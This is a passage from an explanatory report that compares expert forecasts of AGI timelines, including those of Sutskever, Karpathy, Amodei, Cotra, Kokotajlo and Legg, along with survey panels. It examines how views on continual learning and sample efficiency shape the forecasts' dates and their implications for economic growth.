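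The method may include a reliable sense of how well a task is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, whereas simple reinforcement learning gives a model no feedback until a grader scores the finished attempt. A model with such a sense would have a shorter effective horizon, in Cotra's terms. Sutskever expects it to make training more efficient, but he regards generalisation as the deeper problem.

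He expects AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, and imagines it as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He thinks very rapid economic growth could follow once many copies are at work. Until then, companies that use current methods may earn enormous revenues, but he expects their progress to stall. He treats human-like learning as the way to rapid growth, but doesn't argue that it is the only way.

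Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, also expected a long wait, of about a decade. In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he said that agents could not yet do an intern's job because they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and forgot what people told them. He based his estimate on a general feeling, after about 15 years in the field, for how long such problems take, so it is weak evidence about learning in particular.

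Karpathy's more unusual idea is that models remember too much. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a simple chatbot, and had found coding agents of little help. He had written his own method for combining results from several chips training one model, but the agents kept trying to make him use the standard tool. He thinks people generalise well partly because they memorise badly, which forces them to look for patterns. He would like to remove most of the facts from a model and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights that can reason and look up the facts it needs.

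The experiments on memorisation give this idea some support, since Morris and colleagues found that small models began to generalise when they ran out of room to store passages. However, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on very broad knowledge, and a model can look up a theorem only if it has some reason to think of it. Karpathy accepts that a model needs some knowledge to think without constantly looking things up.

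He also explained why models may struggle to learn by reflecting on what they read, as Lampinen and colleagues had them do. A model that reflects on the same chapter ten times produces nearly the same text each time, and training on too much of that text makes the model worse. Lampinen and colleagues got good results with a modest amount of reflection, so the problem may appear only when developers rely on reflection heavily.

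Karpathy doubted that AI would soon automate AI research because models were bad at writing code unlike anything in their training data. A year later, OpenAI's figures for its own research and the results of *TasteVal* make this part of his case look weaker.

### The view that existing methods may be enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that models learn far less efficiently than people, but he guesses that this doesn't matter. In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), he places a model's initial training between human evolution and human learning. On this view, some of the trillions of words a model trains on supply what evolution gives people, so it is misleading to compare all of them with the words a child hears.

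Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large number of AI systems that can match Nobel Prize winners. He was more confident that existing methods would generate trillions of dollars of revenue. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so this could happen without anything like 30 per cent growth. Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. In another interview that month, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that leaving it out might make AI safer.

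Amodei's best example is programming. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code as input. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that few other jobs leave such a complete written record, which limits how far the example applies.

Patel asked about his video editors, who learn his taste over many months. Amodei answered that an AI could study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and then ask Patel questions. This could replace much of that experience if the AI can work out why the editors made their past edits. Amodei also expects longer inputs to help. He equates a million tokens with days or weeks of human learning. A million tokens is about ten working days by the earlier estimate of 12 million tokens for six months at work.

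Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years. His main remaining doubt about the technology was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He has a commercial reason to be confident in Anthropic's methods, and Sutskever has one to expect his rivals to stall.

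Cotra described another way AI might manage without long-term learning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), written after one of her forecasts had failed within weeks. In January she had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40 hours. In February, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra then guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

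She also questioned whether very long tasks require an agent that can remember everything about them. An hour of debugging is hard to divide between people, because each step depends on the one before. Longer projects are easier to divide, and many that take months may be collections of jobs that each take a few weeks. Agents that can each do 80 hours of work might then complete huge projects if some acted as managers and all kept good records.

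Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that their records don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Agents also tend to preserve mistakes in their notes, which would cause further problems. She gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026, an outcome that now looks very unlikely.

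### From faster coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has a model that uses measures of coding ability to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally estimated its date from the length of the tasks that AI could complete in METR's tests. In mid-2026 they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which is their preferred method, on how much AI speeds up programmers.

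In its simplest form, this method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. The wait for an automated coder is then

d × log₂[(U_c − 1) / (U_0 − 1)],

where U_0 is the present speed-up, U_c is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2, 20 and five months respectively, so the wait is

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

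which would end in about spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody knows very well. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April survey, while METR's study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. With a starting value of 1.04, the wait would be about 44 months.

The full model then simulates what happens as AI takes over more of the research. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and how much it learns from them depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. The results lead to better algorithms, which produce AI with better coding and taste, and that AI speeds up the next round. Eventually the AI in the model becomes at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

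The model, as described, has no separate term for sample efficiency or learning on the job. Both can still affect the forecast indirectly. If poor learning makes agents less useful to programmers, it reduces the present speed-up, and research taste partly reflects how much an AI learns from each experiment. But the forecast could be too early if learning matters little for the work that agents already do and a great deal for the rest.

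In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling faster than they had thought and that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. None of the reasons they listed concerned how models learn. The mid-year revision moved the dates only slightly earlier, and the forecasters clarified that they assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it.

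### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This suggests that most of them thought something was missing, but it may have been reliability or physical skills rather than learning. The question also didn't cover economic growth.

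The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, also gave an 80 per cent chance but expected it in 2047.

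The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the milestone isn't reached this century. Combining the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 per cent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). A footnote in the survey summary defines the milestone differently, as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which makes the date harder to interpret.

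The same panel expects very large effects sooner. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable in importance to electricity, and another 35 per cent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture or something even bigger. The combined 70 per cent compares with about 20 per cent for AGI by 2039. Many panellists evidently think AI can change the world enormously before it can outperform professionals at nearly everything. This is some evidence against the claim that transformation requires general human-like ability, but AI could be that important without increasing growth tenfold, and these questions did not mention learning.

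The panel has also underestimated the speed of some recent progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, and METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved 14 years before that deadline.

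In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they predicted would happen within six months took 6 to 18 months. This is a good reason to take company leaders' forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of economic growth.

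### Different milestones and different views of learning

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI much sooner than the panel does. Digg reports that in November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. By minimal AGI he means AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. His colleague Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Both men estimate only when AGI will arrive, although their definitions of it could include a person's ability to learn.

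| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date | View of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | The main thing missing |
| Karpathy | Agents that can work like employees | About 2035 | One of several gaps |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses" | 2027 to 2029, at roughly even odds | Existing methods may be enough |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | About 2028 | No separate term in the model |
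| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028, at 65% | None given with the date |
| Median expert on the panel | AI that beats strong professionals | 2050, if this century | None given with the date |

Legg's forecast and the panel's are more than 20 years apart, partly because their milestones differ. A typical person is far below the 90th percentile in most professions, and the panel's system also has to be on sale at a reasonable price. But these differences probably don't explain most of the gap. In April, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that by July 2029 AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing complicated machines. That is a higher standard of ability than the panel's, yet his date is about 20 years earlier.

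Sutskever and Amodei are both describing AI that could do almost any intellectual job, so their disagreement has more to do with learning. The middle of Sutskever's range is about 2038, compared with about 2028 for Amodei's. Their different views of learning may account for up to ten years of the gap, though they could also disagree about how quickly research will solve the other problems.

People who agree about learning can still expect very different dates. Patel, for example, shares Sutskever's view that models lack something important but expects superintelligence by 2030. Lifland's date is two years later than Kokotajlo's, though both used the same model and milestone. The panel's slow forecasts for software and mathematics suggest that many of its members expect slower progress in general, whatever they think about learning.

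Sutskever thinks a human-like learner could bring very rapid growth, but Karpathy sees AI as a continuation of computing, which has gradually been taking over work for decades. According to Patel's summary of his interview with Karpathy, Karpathy expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2 per cent growth of the past two and a half centuries. If Karpathy is right, AI could learn as fast as a person and still fall far short of Cotra's standard.
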